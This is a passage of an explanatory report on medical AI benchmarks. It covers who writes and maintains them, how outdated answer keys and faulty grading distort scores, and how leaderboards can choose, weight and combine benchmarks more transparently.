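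HealthBench's physicians had practised in 60 countries, but this doesn't guarantee that the cases fit each country. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenyan researchers, Mutisya and colleagues, criticised the benchmark in 2025 for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical conditions. They also objected that it relies on expert opinion where stronger evidence exists, and proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines from Kenya, South Africa and the World Health Organization.

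Neither critique shows that a different panel would change which model ranks first. *Beyond the Rubric* relies on case examples, and the Kenyan researchers did not run their alternative. The examples do show that correct local advice can lose points, which could mislead a clinic about whether a model is good enough to use. *Beyond the Rubric* recommends keeping HealthBench as a common core and adding checks for each region, dated so that users can see when local advice may be out of date. This would keep models comparable while crediting advice that is right for a particular place.

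### When the developer employs the experts

Expert time is expensive, and the companies that can most easily afford it often have their own models in the comparison. OpenAI organised the physicians' work on HealthBench Professional, chose which cases to keep, supplied the grader and published its own models' results. Even if the physicians in such a project write every criterion honestly, the benchmark could still favour the sponsor, because the sponsor decides which kinds of work to include. To detect this bias, outsiders would need to know which cases the company rejected and why, because disclosing payments would not reveal it.

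In OpenAI's defence, the company released the benchmark openly, so other groups can run it. It also points to MedHELM and Medmarks, where its models rank near the top. This support is only partly independent, because a small OpenAI model helped grade the open-ended answers in Medmarks. On the Medmarks tasks with checkable answers, a Google model came first.

Experts' incentives also affect how reliable their judgement is. HLE's makers offered prizes for questions that models failed, and models could fail a question because its official answer was wrong. Paying reviewers for each confirmed error would give them a reason to look for such mistakes. HLE's makers started a "bug bounty" for errors only after releasing the exam.

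### Expert opinion and records of use

Benchmark makers can also learn what matters by looking at what people do. HealthBench Professional covers writing and documentation, medical research, and questions about care. These three kinds of work reflect common ways clinicians use ChatGPT, according to the abstract of OpenAI's paper. MedHELM instead used a task list that clinicians had reviewed.

The different approaches behind MedHELM and HealthBench Professional led to different mixes of tasks. Administration has 14% of the weight in MedHELM but no category in HealthBench Professional. Writing and documentation make up 27% of the cases in HealthBench Professional, while clinical notes have 16% of the weight in MedHELM. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how clinicians spend their time, because MedHELM's reflect which datasets were available and HealthBench Professional's reflect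 OpenAI's preference for difficult cases.

Experts can overlook routine work that people do without thinking, and work that belongs to someone else. They may also remember a dramatic case more easily than a small error that happens every day. Usage records can correct for this because they show how often people ask for each kind of help.

But usage records contain only what people brought to a particular tool. If a hospital forbids staff to paste patient records into a chatbot, tasks that need those records will look rare. Clinicians who got poor help with a task may have stopped asking. Non-users leave no records, and 28% of US doctors did not use AI in clinical practice, according to a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association. Frequency is also a poor guide to harm, since a rare question about an overdose can matter more than hundreds of requests to shorten a letter.

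When the two sources disagree, knowing why helps decide how much weight to give a task. Clinicians might rarely ask a chatbot to check a medication list because they don't need help, or because the chatbot can't open the patient's record. If they don't need help, the task can have a small place in the benchmark. But if the chatbot lacks access, a hospital that plans to connect a model to its records should test the task thoroughly, even if it rarely appears in the logs.

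## Why should experts stay involved after a benchmark is released?

Experts should stay involved because the answers in a medical benchmark can become wrong after its release, and software misses some of these errors. Scripts and engineers can do much of the maintenance, but clinicians are most useful for settling the cases that software flags and for deciding what the next version should test.

After a benchmark is released, medical knowledge changes, and so does the work that people give to models. Questions leak into training data or become too easy, and some faults come to light only once people use the benchmark. Experts should stay involved mainly because noticing some of these problems takes professional knowledge; otherwise, a good engineer would be enough.

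### When the right answer changes

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive antibiotics after an episode of acute rheumatic fever that did not affect the heart. The keyed answer was 10 years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review article. But the Australian guideline had cut the 10 years to five in 2020. As a result, 19 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight got the point for the old one.

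AusClinBench guarded against outdated answers with a script that fetches each source again and checks that it still contains the sentence supporting the answer. The script catches edits to a web page, but it misses cases where a new guideline replaces the advice in an old article, because the article itself doesn't change. Epstein, a general practitioner, found an error of this kind while analysing the questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health.

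That error moved each model's score by only 0.7 points. The damage can be much greater in fields where guidelines change quickly. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared the answers in MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on US cancer guidelines, with the latest guidelines. For the main type of liver cancer, 92.2% of the questions still matched. For the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year, only 43.8% did.

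The researchers also trained a small model on current guidelines, using four question formats, and tested each version on lung cancer questions from MedGUIDE and from their own, up-to-date SEER-Bench:

| Version of the model | MedGUIDE, mostly outdated answers | SEER-Bench, current answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Trained on fill-in-the-blank questions | 28.7% | 55.1% |
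| Trained on short-answer questions | 26.8% | 53.2% |
| Trained on multiple-select questions | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Trained on matching questions | 23.2% | 58.4% |

The two rankings are almost opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.9. Outdated answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. SEER-Bench, for example, asks about the stage of a cancer. Still, anyone relying on MedGUIDE would have concluded that teaching the model current medicine had made it worse.

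A better script could catch many outdated answers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses a language model to find earlier guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, then writes questions whose options include both the old and the current advice. A benchmark operator could use the same search to flag questions that cite a superseded guideline. But the search would probably have missed the rheumatic fever error, because that answer came from a review article rather than an earlier edition of the guideline.

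### When the work changes

Most medical benchmarks were designed for models that answer questions, but developers now also build agents that search records and order tests. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* covers 223 studies. In a PLOS Medicine perspective article, *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark for agents must assess the whole course of a case. They want it to measure whether each action makes sense when the agent takes it, and whether the agent avoids unsafe steps and omissions as well as unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

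Suppose two agents each see a young woman with abdominal pain and correctly diagnose appendicitis. One takes a history, checks whether she is pregnant and orders a blood test and an ultrasound. The other immediately orders a CT scan, an MRI and two referrals, and never asks about pregnancy. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would rate them equally. The same problem would arise in AgentClinic, a simulation used in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, if only the diagnosis were scored, because the model playing the doctor has up to 20 turns before it must name one.

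The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment of its own. Its criteria can conflict, since an extra scan may be wasteful in one hospital but a sensible precaution in another. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore want panels from several specialties to agree on a range of acceptable practice and update it as evidence changes. Engineers can count the scans an agent orders, but they need these experts to decide how many are too many.

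### Questions that leak or become too easy

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published patient cases from different periods. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when they dated from before its training cutoff, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer when they came later. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to leaked cases and outdated knowledge, but the later cases may also have been harder.

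Engineers can handle most of this problem. They can keep questions private, compare scores on old and new cases, and drop questions that every model gets right. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* automatically selects questions from eight existing datasets, keeping only those that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. But this kind of filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, so the selected questions need checking. Medical professionals were asked to confirm that the MedicalAgentsBench questions required deep reasoning, which is different from checking that the answer keys were correct.

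### Faults that appear in use

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from written notes. GPT-4 extracted the facts used to calculate each reference answer. Researchers adopted the benchmark widely. The MedHELM team included it in their suite, and Anthropic reported results on it when launching a healthcare product.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the 1,047 test questions in a clinical benchmark and estimated that at least 27% of the reference answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher with the revised answers.

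The audit used little physician time. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each answer without seeing the original, and Ye and colleagues accepted a new answer only if most copies agreed. Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. They agreed with 37 of the new answers and 10 of the original ones. The new answers were clearly better, but the physicians still disagreed with 13 of them. Only one physician answered each question, and could also have made mistakes.

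Other faults take little or no medical knowledge to fix. AusClinBench marked some models wrong for writing "the entire limb" when the key said "entire_limb". A program that ignored punctuation and capital letters could fix 25 of 107 suspected failures of this kind. Most of the others were paraphrases, which somebody had to read.

### Which jobs need a clinician?

| Problem | What a script or engineer can do | What a clinician adds |
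|---|---|---|
| A guideline changes | Watch for new editions and flag the affected questions | Decides whether the answer has changed |
| Models do new kinds of work | Record each action and its cost | Says which steps are unsafe or wasteful |
| Questions leak or become too easy | Keep questions private, compare scores by date and drop easy questions | Checks that new cases are realistic and defends routine tasks that still matter |
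| Answers are wrong | Recalculate them and list disagreements | Settles the disputed answers |
| The scoring software is faulty | Fix it | Judges whether two medical phrases mean the same thing |

Comparing models' answers with the answer key is an easy way to find possible errors, but a disagreement doesn't show which is right. In AusClinBench, most models answered a question about rheumatic fever correctly when the key was wrong. But all 28 models were wrong about a vaccine recommendation that had recently changed, and 25 of them gave the old rule. Changing the key to match the majority of models would have corrected the rheumatic fever answer but made the vaccine answer wrong.

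### Few benchmarks have a maintenance plan

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's life from design to long-term upkeep. It found no clear maintenance plan for 45 of the benchmarks (80%) and no clear audit or expert review of the data for 31 (55%). Because 35 (63%) had no public channel for feedback, a clinician who noticed a wrong answer would often have had no obvious place to report it.

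The figures describe what benchmark makers have published. A language model proposed the scores, three researchers in language processing checked and adjusted them, and missing information was scored as zero. Teams may correct errors without having published a plan, or fail to follow a plan they did publish.

### Two living benchmarks

A living benchmark is one whose makers keep adding, correcting and retiring items. LiveClin and LiveMedBench (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) both use recent patient cases and language models to write test material, but the amount of work physicians do differs greatly between them.

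| | LiveClin | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Peer-reviewed case reports from the first half of 2025 | Discussions since 2023 in four online medical communities, with replies from verified physicians |
| Size | 1,407 cases with 6,605 questions | 2,756 cases with 16,702 grading criteria |
| Task | Answer a series of multiple-choice questions as a case develops, often using images | Write advice in reply to a patient's question |
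| Planned updates | Full replacement every January and July | New cases every week |
| Who writes the test material | Two agents based on o3 | Three agents that select and edit cases, and a fourth model that writes criteria |
| Human checks | 239 physicians reviewed every set of questions | Two physicians reviewed 50 cases and their 292 criteria |
| Best result | 35.7% of cases | 39.2% of points (GPT-5.2) |

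The two best results are not comparable. A model passes a LiveClin case only if it answers every question correctly, and cases average 4.7 questions. If mistakes were independent, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would pass about 35% of the cases. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better than attending physicians but worse than the more senior chief physicians.

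On LiveMedBench, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their training data ended than on the full set, though by four points at most. When Yan and colleagues let six models look up medical information for cases from January 2026, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Outdated knowledge therefore seems to explain little of GPT-5.2's failures, unless the search missed information the model needed.

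### How much physician time did the checks need?

LiveClin's physicians spent 1,772 hours checking 1,869 sets of questions, or nearly an hour per set, at a cost of about $42,000. They removed 47 sets, or 2.5%, which works out to about $900 per set removed. They may also have improved some of the 1,822 sets they kept.

In a separate experiment, physicians who wrote questions did no better than the two AI agents. Reviewers accepted 92.5% of the physicians' questions and 93.0% of the agents'. Of the physicians' questions, 38.5% were answered correctly by all three older models, compared with 5.5% of the agents' questions. Physicians don't seem to be needed to write questions for this kind of exam.

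Having LiveClin's physicians check a random 200 sets would have cost about $4,500. The check would have shown roughly how many sets in the benchmark were faulty, but most of the faulty ones would have stayed in it. An error rate of 2.5% would rarely change the order of models whose scores are far apart, but it could change the order of GPT-5 and InternVL-3.5, which scored 35.5% and 34.4%.

LiveMedBench shows the risk of checking too little. The two physicians approved nearly all the cases, but one rejected 4% of the grading criteria and the other 9%. With six criteria per case, 22% to 43% of cases would have at least one bad criterion if the errors were spread at random. The automatic grader is a bigger concern because its scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the physicians' scores. With 50 cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. More physician time would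 probably be more useful for grading than for checking cases.

The comparison suggests that physicians can check a few hundred items per release, plus any that software flags, rather than every item. However, it is not a controlled experiment, because the two benchmarks use different sources, tasks and models.

The LiveClin and LiveMedBench teams don't seem to have asked their reviewers which cases belonged in the benchmarks. LiveClin's physicians checked that each question matched the case report and that a reader could work out the answer. The LiveClin team aimed for 20 cases from each of 72 disease groups, so a rare group can count as much as a common one. LiveMedBench's cases depend on what people post online. Using recent cases doesn't remove this kind of selection bias. Even older models rank differently on the two benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 scoring higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LiveClin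 but lower on LiveMedBench.

### Comparing scores over time

One objection to living benchmarks is that scores from different versions measure different things. When Epstein turned nine more open questions in AusClinBench into multiple-choice ones, every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The Open LLM Leaderboard had the same problem when it replaced all its benchmarks.

Even if a benchmark never changes, the meaning of its scores can change from one year to the next. For example, a model that learns the current lung cancer guideline may lose points on MedGUIDE if the test still follows an older one. It is better to change the test openly and number the versions. Epstein publishes a list of releases that shows which scores are comparable. AusClinBench stores the models' answers, so correcting the answer key for its rheumatic fever question did not require asking the models again. But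 in a second test, the prompt included the outdated rule, so those answers were unusable and could only be replaced by running the test again.

Anchor items, which stay the same across versions, help show whether the models or the test changed. Suppose model X scored 70% on last year's version and model Y scored 66% on this year's. Both versions contain the same 100 anchor questions, and X answered 60 of them correctly while Y answered 68. Y did better on the shared questions, so its lower overall score probably means the new questions are harder.

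Anchors fail if they leak, which makes newer models look better, or if medical guidance changes, which can make newer models look worse. Engineers can keep anchors private, and clinicians can choose topics where the guidance is stable. Going by the MedGUIDE audit, liver cancer would supply better anchors than lung cancer. But anchors from stable fields can't show whether models keep up in fields that change quickly, so they should make up only part of a test.

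An operator can also run older models on the new version, as LiveClin does for each update. LiveClin also tested nine models on separate sets of cases from July and August 2025. Compared with the first half of the year, every model scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on the July cases and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower on the August cases. Such uniform shifts would be surprising if chance had much effect, but they do suggest that the cases varied in difficulty without changing the models' order. This method works only while the older models remain available.

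### Cost and capture

Expert labour is expensive. LiveClin estimates that each update costs $53,500, including $45,000 for quality checks. Two updates a year would cost $107,000, even with physicians paid only $24 an hour. The audit of MedCalc-Bench was cheaper because software screened everything and physicians reviewed only 50 of the disputed questions. However, the five copies of one model used for screening can all make the same mistake, and physicians never see an answer if the copies agree with the original. A benchmark team should therefore also have physicians check a random sample of the undisputed answers.

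A standing panel can also become captured, meaning it begins to serve a developer, a specialty or its own earlier decisions. A conflict of interest can arise even when one person makes the decisions. Epstein planned to test whether the best model was clearly above or below 90% accuracy, but raised the threshold to 95% after seeing some results. The higher threshold made it easier to conclude that models fail, and that conclusion would have been a reason to continue the project. Epstein disclosed all this, and the result was inconclusive under either threshold. Readers could judge whether the change mattered only because the dates were published.

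Fixed terms for panel members would make capture less likely, and so would requiring them to decide on a correction before they see which models gain from it. The panel should publish its reasons and any dissent. Outsiders also need a way to report errors, which most benchmarks in the MedCheck study lacked.

### A workable arrangement

Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions in 12 fields, and each field has a named editor responsible for its 50 questions. The editors need not all be physicians. Epstein plans to have two general practitioners review the AusClinBench answers, and suggests adding a pharmacist for questions about subsidised medicines and a billing specialist for questions about fees.

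Every question lists its source, the date the rule took effect and the date of its next review. The lung cancer editor reviews the questions whenever the guideline changes, while an editor in a field that changes more slowly reviews them once a year. Between reviews, a script checks for new guidelines and for questions where many models' answers differ from the answer key. The editor has to respond to each alert from the script, even if the answer stays the same.

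Corrections to answers go into a minor version, such as 2.1, and the team rescores the stored responses. Once a year, the team adds new questions in a major version, such as 3.0, and keeps about a fifth of the old questions as anchors. Before each major version, the editors also meet to discuss which kinds of work are missing from the benchmark, because no script checks for this.

If each editor spent two days a year on reviews, the total would be 192 hours, or about $4,600 at LiveClin's hourly rate. The cost would be considerably higher where doctors earn more, and writing new questions would add to it. Chen and colleagues want host institutions to commit long-term funding and technical support so that maintenance doesn't stop when the original researchers move on.

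## How can a leaderboard choose and weight its benchmarks better?

An operator can reduce benchmark selection bias by listing the tasks models will be used for before looking for datasets, explaining the weights, and showing how much the ranking depends on the tasks and weights chosen. Users can then apply their own weights and test a few models on their own data. These steps let a user such as a hospital see where its needs differ from the operator's assumptions, though they don't make the choice of benchmarks neutral.

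### 1. List the work before the datasets

A leaderboard operator can find and publish the gaps in its coverage by starting from a list of tasks, as MedHELM did. The available datasets alone don't show what is missing.

When a leaderboard has no relevant test for a task, it can list the gap instead of filling it with whatever test is available. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company's healthcare index has included a test of customer support in banking, as well as general business tests. A hospital would have found an entry reading "hospital software: no test yet" more useful.

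The most thorough example of starting from the work comes from outside medicine. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built a benchmark of professional work for OpenAI:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, as long as the work was mostly digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks in a US government database were digital, after weighting tasks by relevance, importance and frequency.
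3. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet.
4. Other experts reviewed the tasks, giving each one five reviews on average.
5. Professionals from the same occupation compared models' work with the human version without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

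The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI publicly released 220 of the tasks, and the team found that these cover 25 of the 35 occupational skills in the government database.

In the 2025 results, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the professional's, the highest share among seven models. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%. The mix of tasks still affected which model won. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), GPT-5 beat the professionals on 22% of plain-text tasks, compared with only 14% for Claude, while Claude did far better on spreadsheets and slides.

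Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives current rankings on the public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856). Each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points, and on the usual Elo scale a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically tied. These ratings don't measure how close the models are to professionals, because language models do the judging and the company sets the scale by fixing another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

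GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that require personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people, which excludes much hospital work. Its requests are also unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

GDPval selects occupations by economic weight but doesn't use that weight in scoring. Each occupation has five public tasks, so one with a huge wage bill counts the same as one with a much smaller bill. The win rate also doesn't reflect how bad a loss is. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis, yet each counted the same as a loss over poor formatting. A good task list helps prevent omissions, but the operator still has to decide how much each task matters.

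### 2. Set the weights openly

A sensible weight reflects how often a task comes up and how much an error costs. Suppose a hospital does task b n_b times a month, an error costs c_b, and a model gets a share s_b of the cases right. The expected monthly cost of the model's errors is

Σ n_b c_b (1 − s_b)

The model with the lowest cost is also the one with the highest weighted score, if each weight is proportional to n_b × c_b.

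In this hypothetical example, a hospital is choosing between two models for three tasks. The cost of misdirecting a referral is set at 1, and the other costs are multiples of it.

| Task | Cases a month | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting referrals | 6,000 | 1 | 96% | 90% |
| Drafting discharge summaries | 2,000 | 3 | 94% | 88% |
| Checking medication lists | 1,000 | 20 | 88% | 95% |

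The leaderboard weights the three tasks equally, but the hospital could use either frequency alone or frequency multiplied by cost:

| Weighting | Referrals | Summaries | Medication lists | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard: equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | **92.7** | 91.0 |
| Hospital: frequency only | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | **94.7** | 90.1 |
| Hospital: frequency × cost | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% | 90.6 | **92.8** |

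The leaderboard ranks A above B, but the hospital should pick B if it accepts these error costs. B makes 890 errors a month and A makes 480, but A's errors cost more in total (3,000 units, compared with 2,320 for B) because A gets more medication lists wrong.

The hospital doesn't have to agree on exactly 20. With the other numbers unchanged, B is the better choice whenever a medication error is more than about 10 times as bad as a misdirected referral. Pharmacists, nurses and doctors can probably agree on whether it passes that threshold more easily than on a precise weight.

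As with CSEDB, publishing the weights lets readers dispute them. For example, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its main index to factual accuracy and 5% to avoiding made-up answers, both measured with the same set of questions. A hospital might well want to give the larger weight to avoiding made-up answers.

A weighted average also lets a model offset dangerous work on one task with excellent work on another. A minimum standard prevents this. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in that index, gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, however much of the work it completes. The hospital could similarly reject any model that gets fewer than 90% of medication lists right, which would rule out A. But a model just below the line would fail even if the shortfall were due to chance.

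Even when a leaderboard publishes its benchmark weights, people can still disagree about values. Someone has to decide how many hours of wasted staff time are as bad as one missed allergy, and patients may answer differently from managers. If they do, the operator can publish a ranking for each view.

### 3. Show how fragile the ranking is

The simplest check is to leave out each benchmark in turn and recompute the ranking. In the hospital example, with the remaining tasks weighted equally, this gives:

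| Task left out | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | **92.7** | 91.0 |
| Sorting referrals | 91.0 | **91.5** |
| Drafting discharge summaries | 92.0 | **92.5** |
| Checking medication lists | **95.0** | 89.0 |

A loses its lead if either of the two tasks it does well on is missing, so its first place is fragile.

The operator can also draw thousands of random sets of weights and record each model's rank for each set. By the weighted-sum condition given earlier, A leads whenever medication lists have less than 6/13, or about 46%, of the weight. If all combinations of weights are equally likely, A comes first in 71% of draws. The leaderboard could report that percentage along with each model's range of ranks, which is first to second for both.

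The 71% depends on which weights the operator allows, so it is not the probability that A is the better choice for a particular hospital. A hospital with good reasons to give medication lists a weight of 62.5% should still choose B. The operator should therefore also publish the range of weights it allows, for example from half to double the default.

Operators sometimes report the effect of a single change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its graders and one test in August, it said the rankings stayed largely consistent. A published range of ranks would show readers how much each model's rank could shift under many possible changes.

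These checks can also give false reassurance. If a suite has five similar exams, leaving out any one changes little because the other four remain, so operators should also try leaving out whole categories. They should also resample the questions to estimate how much the results vary by chance. None of these checks covers tasks that the suite doesn't include.

### 4. Consider other ways to combine the scores

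Perhaps a better aggregation rule could make the weights matter less. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, borrow rules from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. Their software offers eight voting rules, including these:

| Rule | Which model wins | When it makes sense |
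|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The one that ranks first on the most tasks | Being the best at individual tasks matters most |
| Borda | The one with the most points, earning one for each model it beats on each task | Every position in the ranking matters |
| Threshold | The one that ranks last on the fewest tasks | The user wants to avoid weak spots |
| Copeland | The one with the best record against other models, where being ahead on more tasks wins the match | The user wants a model that beats most rivals |

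Borda gives the same order as a plain win rate, and the other three rules also work without a common unit.

The rule for combining scores can change who ranks first. On GLUE, a suite of language tasks, Rofin and colleagues found that the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher under some voting rules than under the mean. On its successor, SuperGLUE, three rules ranked humans first, while the mean did not. The models are now very old, but the result shows that a claim that models have overtaken people can depend on which rule is used.

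Even when people agree on the weights, the ranking can still depend on how the measures are combined. Rofin and colleagues also ranked seven small models with weights of 40% for performance, 30% for efficiency and 30% for fairness. DistilBERT came first when they applied a weighted Borda count to all the measures at once, but ALBERT came first when they ranked the models within each of the three groups and then combined those rankings. The researchers acknowledge that there is no correct ranking to check the rules against.

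A mathematical result explains why no voting rule can be ideal. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about elections, to leaderboards. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

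- No single task always determines the overall order.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the leaderboard.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models are present.

Win rates fail the last condition, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows. Three models, here called A, B and C, take nine tasks, and then a fourth model, D, joins:

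| Tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie, each winning 10 of 18 comparisons. When D is added, B beats it on all nine tasks and A beats it on only six, so B leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the results between A and B haven't changed on any task.

A mean score avoids this problem, but a common unit doesn't make the tasks count equally. A task whose scores range from 20 to 90 has more influence than one whose scores range from 80 to 85. To correct for this, the operator has to decide how many points on one task equal one point on the other, which is again a choice of weights.

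### Why varied suites are less stable

Zhang and Hardt also studied 18 real suites, seven that use mean scores and 11 that use win rates. They measured each suite's diversity on a scale from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings are as varied as random ones. They then searched for changes that would shift the overall ranking as much as possible without changing the order of the models on any task.

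For suites that use mean scores, the change consisted of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This should shrink all the gaps between models on that task by the same proportion. The more diverse the suite, the more its ranking changed, with a correlation of 0.96:

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped places | Largest move, as a share of the greatest possible |
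|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

For suites that use win rates, the study added weaker models and looked at how the order of the leading models changed. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, perhaps partly because some scores were missing.

Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant, but the term is misleading for mean scores, because shrinking every gap on a task has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the task's weight. The search could cut a weight to 1% or less of its original value, which few operators would do by accident. A more realistic test left at least half of each task's answers intact, so no weight fell by more than half. Even then, 13% of the pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard swapped order, and one model moved 45% of the greatest possible distance in the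 ranking.

This trade-off does not justify making suites less varied. A suite that repeats one exam 100 times is perfectly stable, but it is no more informative than the exam. If a varied suite's ranking is unstable, its tasks favour different models, and users need to know that. An operator who adds variety should therefore take more care over the weights and publish the range of ranks. *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calculates both diversity and sensitivity.

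### 5. Let users set the weights, then test locally

No default weighting suits everyone, so a leaderboard can let users choose their own. *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards* (Santy and Bhattacharya, 2021) illustrates this with machine translation. A phone app needs a small model that uses little energy. Live subtitles need speed and text that doesn't keep changing as the speaker talks. In a legal proceeding, the translation has to convey the full meaning, and the model should decline to translate when its confidence is low. Ranking models on quality alone hides these differences and may influence what developers build. Santy and Bhattacharya note that even ALBERT, designed to be small and efficient, got a much larger version to compete on leaderboards.

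Showing category scores is a simpler option and may be enough for many users. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, but its category scores range from 13.0 for science to 40.6 for knowledge work. A total can also rise while performance on one kind of work falls. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the September version of the index. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on its version of GDPval, which tests office tasks. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons on those tasks.

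A vendor can abuse adjustable weights by searching for the combination that most favors its own model. Rofin and colleagues show how to find such weights with simple algebra. Of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE, 10 could match or beat every rival under some set of weights. One of them, T5, did so when two tasks had half the weight each and the others had none. The other 12 could not do so under any weights, so users can rule them out if the suite covers their needs. A buyer can guard against manipulation by setting the weights before looking at the scores.

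Even a ranking with the right weights uses other people's test cases, so the selection method that Sayed and Schuldt propose ends with a trial on the user's own data. The method is mainly for teams that will train a model further. The team first removes models that can't do the task, cost too much to run or have an unsuitable licence. It then considers factors such as language support and whether the developer still maintains the model. Benchmark results count only in the last stage, along with signs of popularity such as downloads, before the team tries out the shortlisted models. Sayed and Schuldt present the method as a starting point and did not test whether it leads to better choices.

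They also don't say how large the trial should be. Suppose a hospital has three models each draft 200 discharge summaries from its own records, and clinicians review them without knowing which model wrote each one. At 15 minutes per summary, the review would take 150 hours. The trial would reveal large differences between the models and problems specific to the hospital, such as local abbreviations that a model misreads, but it would be much less informative about rare errors. If a model made no dangerous mistakes in 200 summaries, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 30 patients a month in a hospital that discharges 2,000.

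A shortlist based on MedQA would have left out Llama 3, a good model. To avoid a similar miss, the hospital could also try a model that did well on a very different kind of benchmark, even if that model ranked low overall.

### Buyers and journalists want one number

A hospital's purchasing committee may not have time to study nine categories, and a journalist may have room for only one figure. VentureBeat calls benchmarks a "decision-making tool for enterprises", and Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) used the 47.6% figure to report GDPval's results. If one leaderboard stops publishing a total, readers may switch to one that does.

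This is a good reason to keep a total. It helps buyers narrow hundreds of models to a manageable list, and a shared default makes it harder for each vendor to advertise the weighting it likes best. But the total should be published with the conditions under which it was measured. Axios also reported that models could do the GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Patwardhan and colleagues put the figure for GPT-5 at 90 times, counting only the time the model takes to produce its work. If a professional also checks the work and redoes whatever falls short, the process is only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as working without the model. Both figures are correct, but a manager planning staffing needs the lower one.

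Many readers will copy a single line from a leaderboard, so operators can put the most important qualifications in that line. For example, a medical leaderboard could report a model as "1st overall; 1st to 6th under other reasonable weights; not tested on discharge letters". That is short enough for a headline table, and a hospital that wants help with discharge letters would know to look further.
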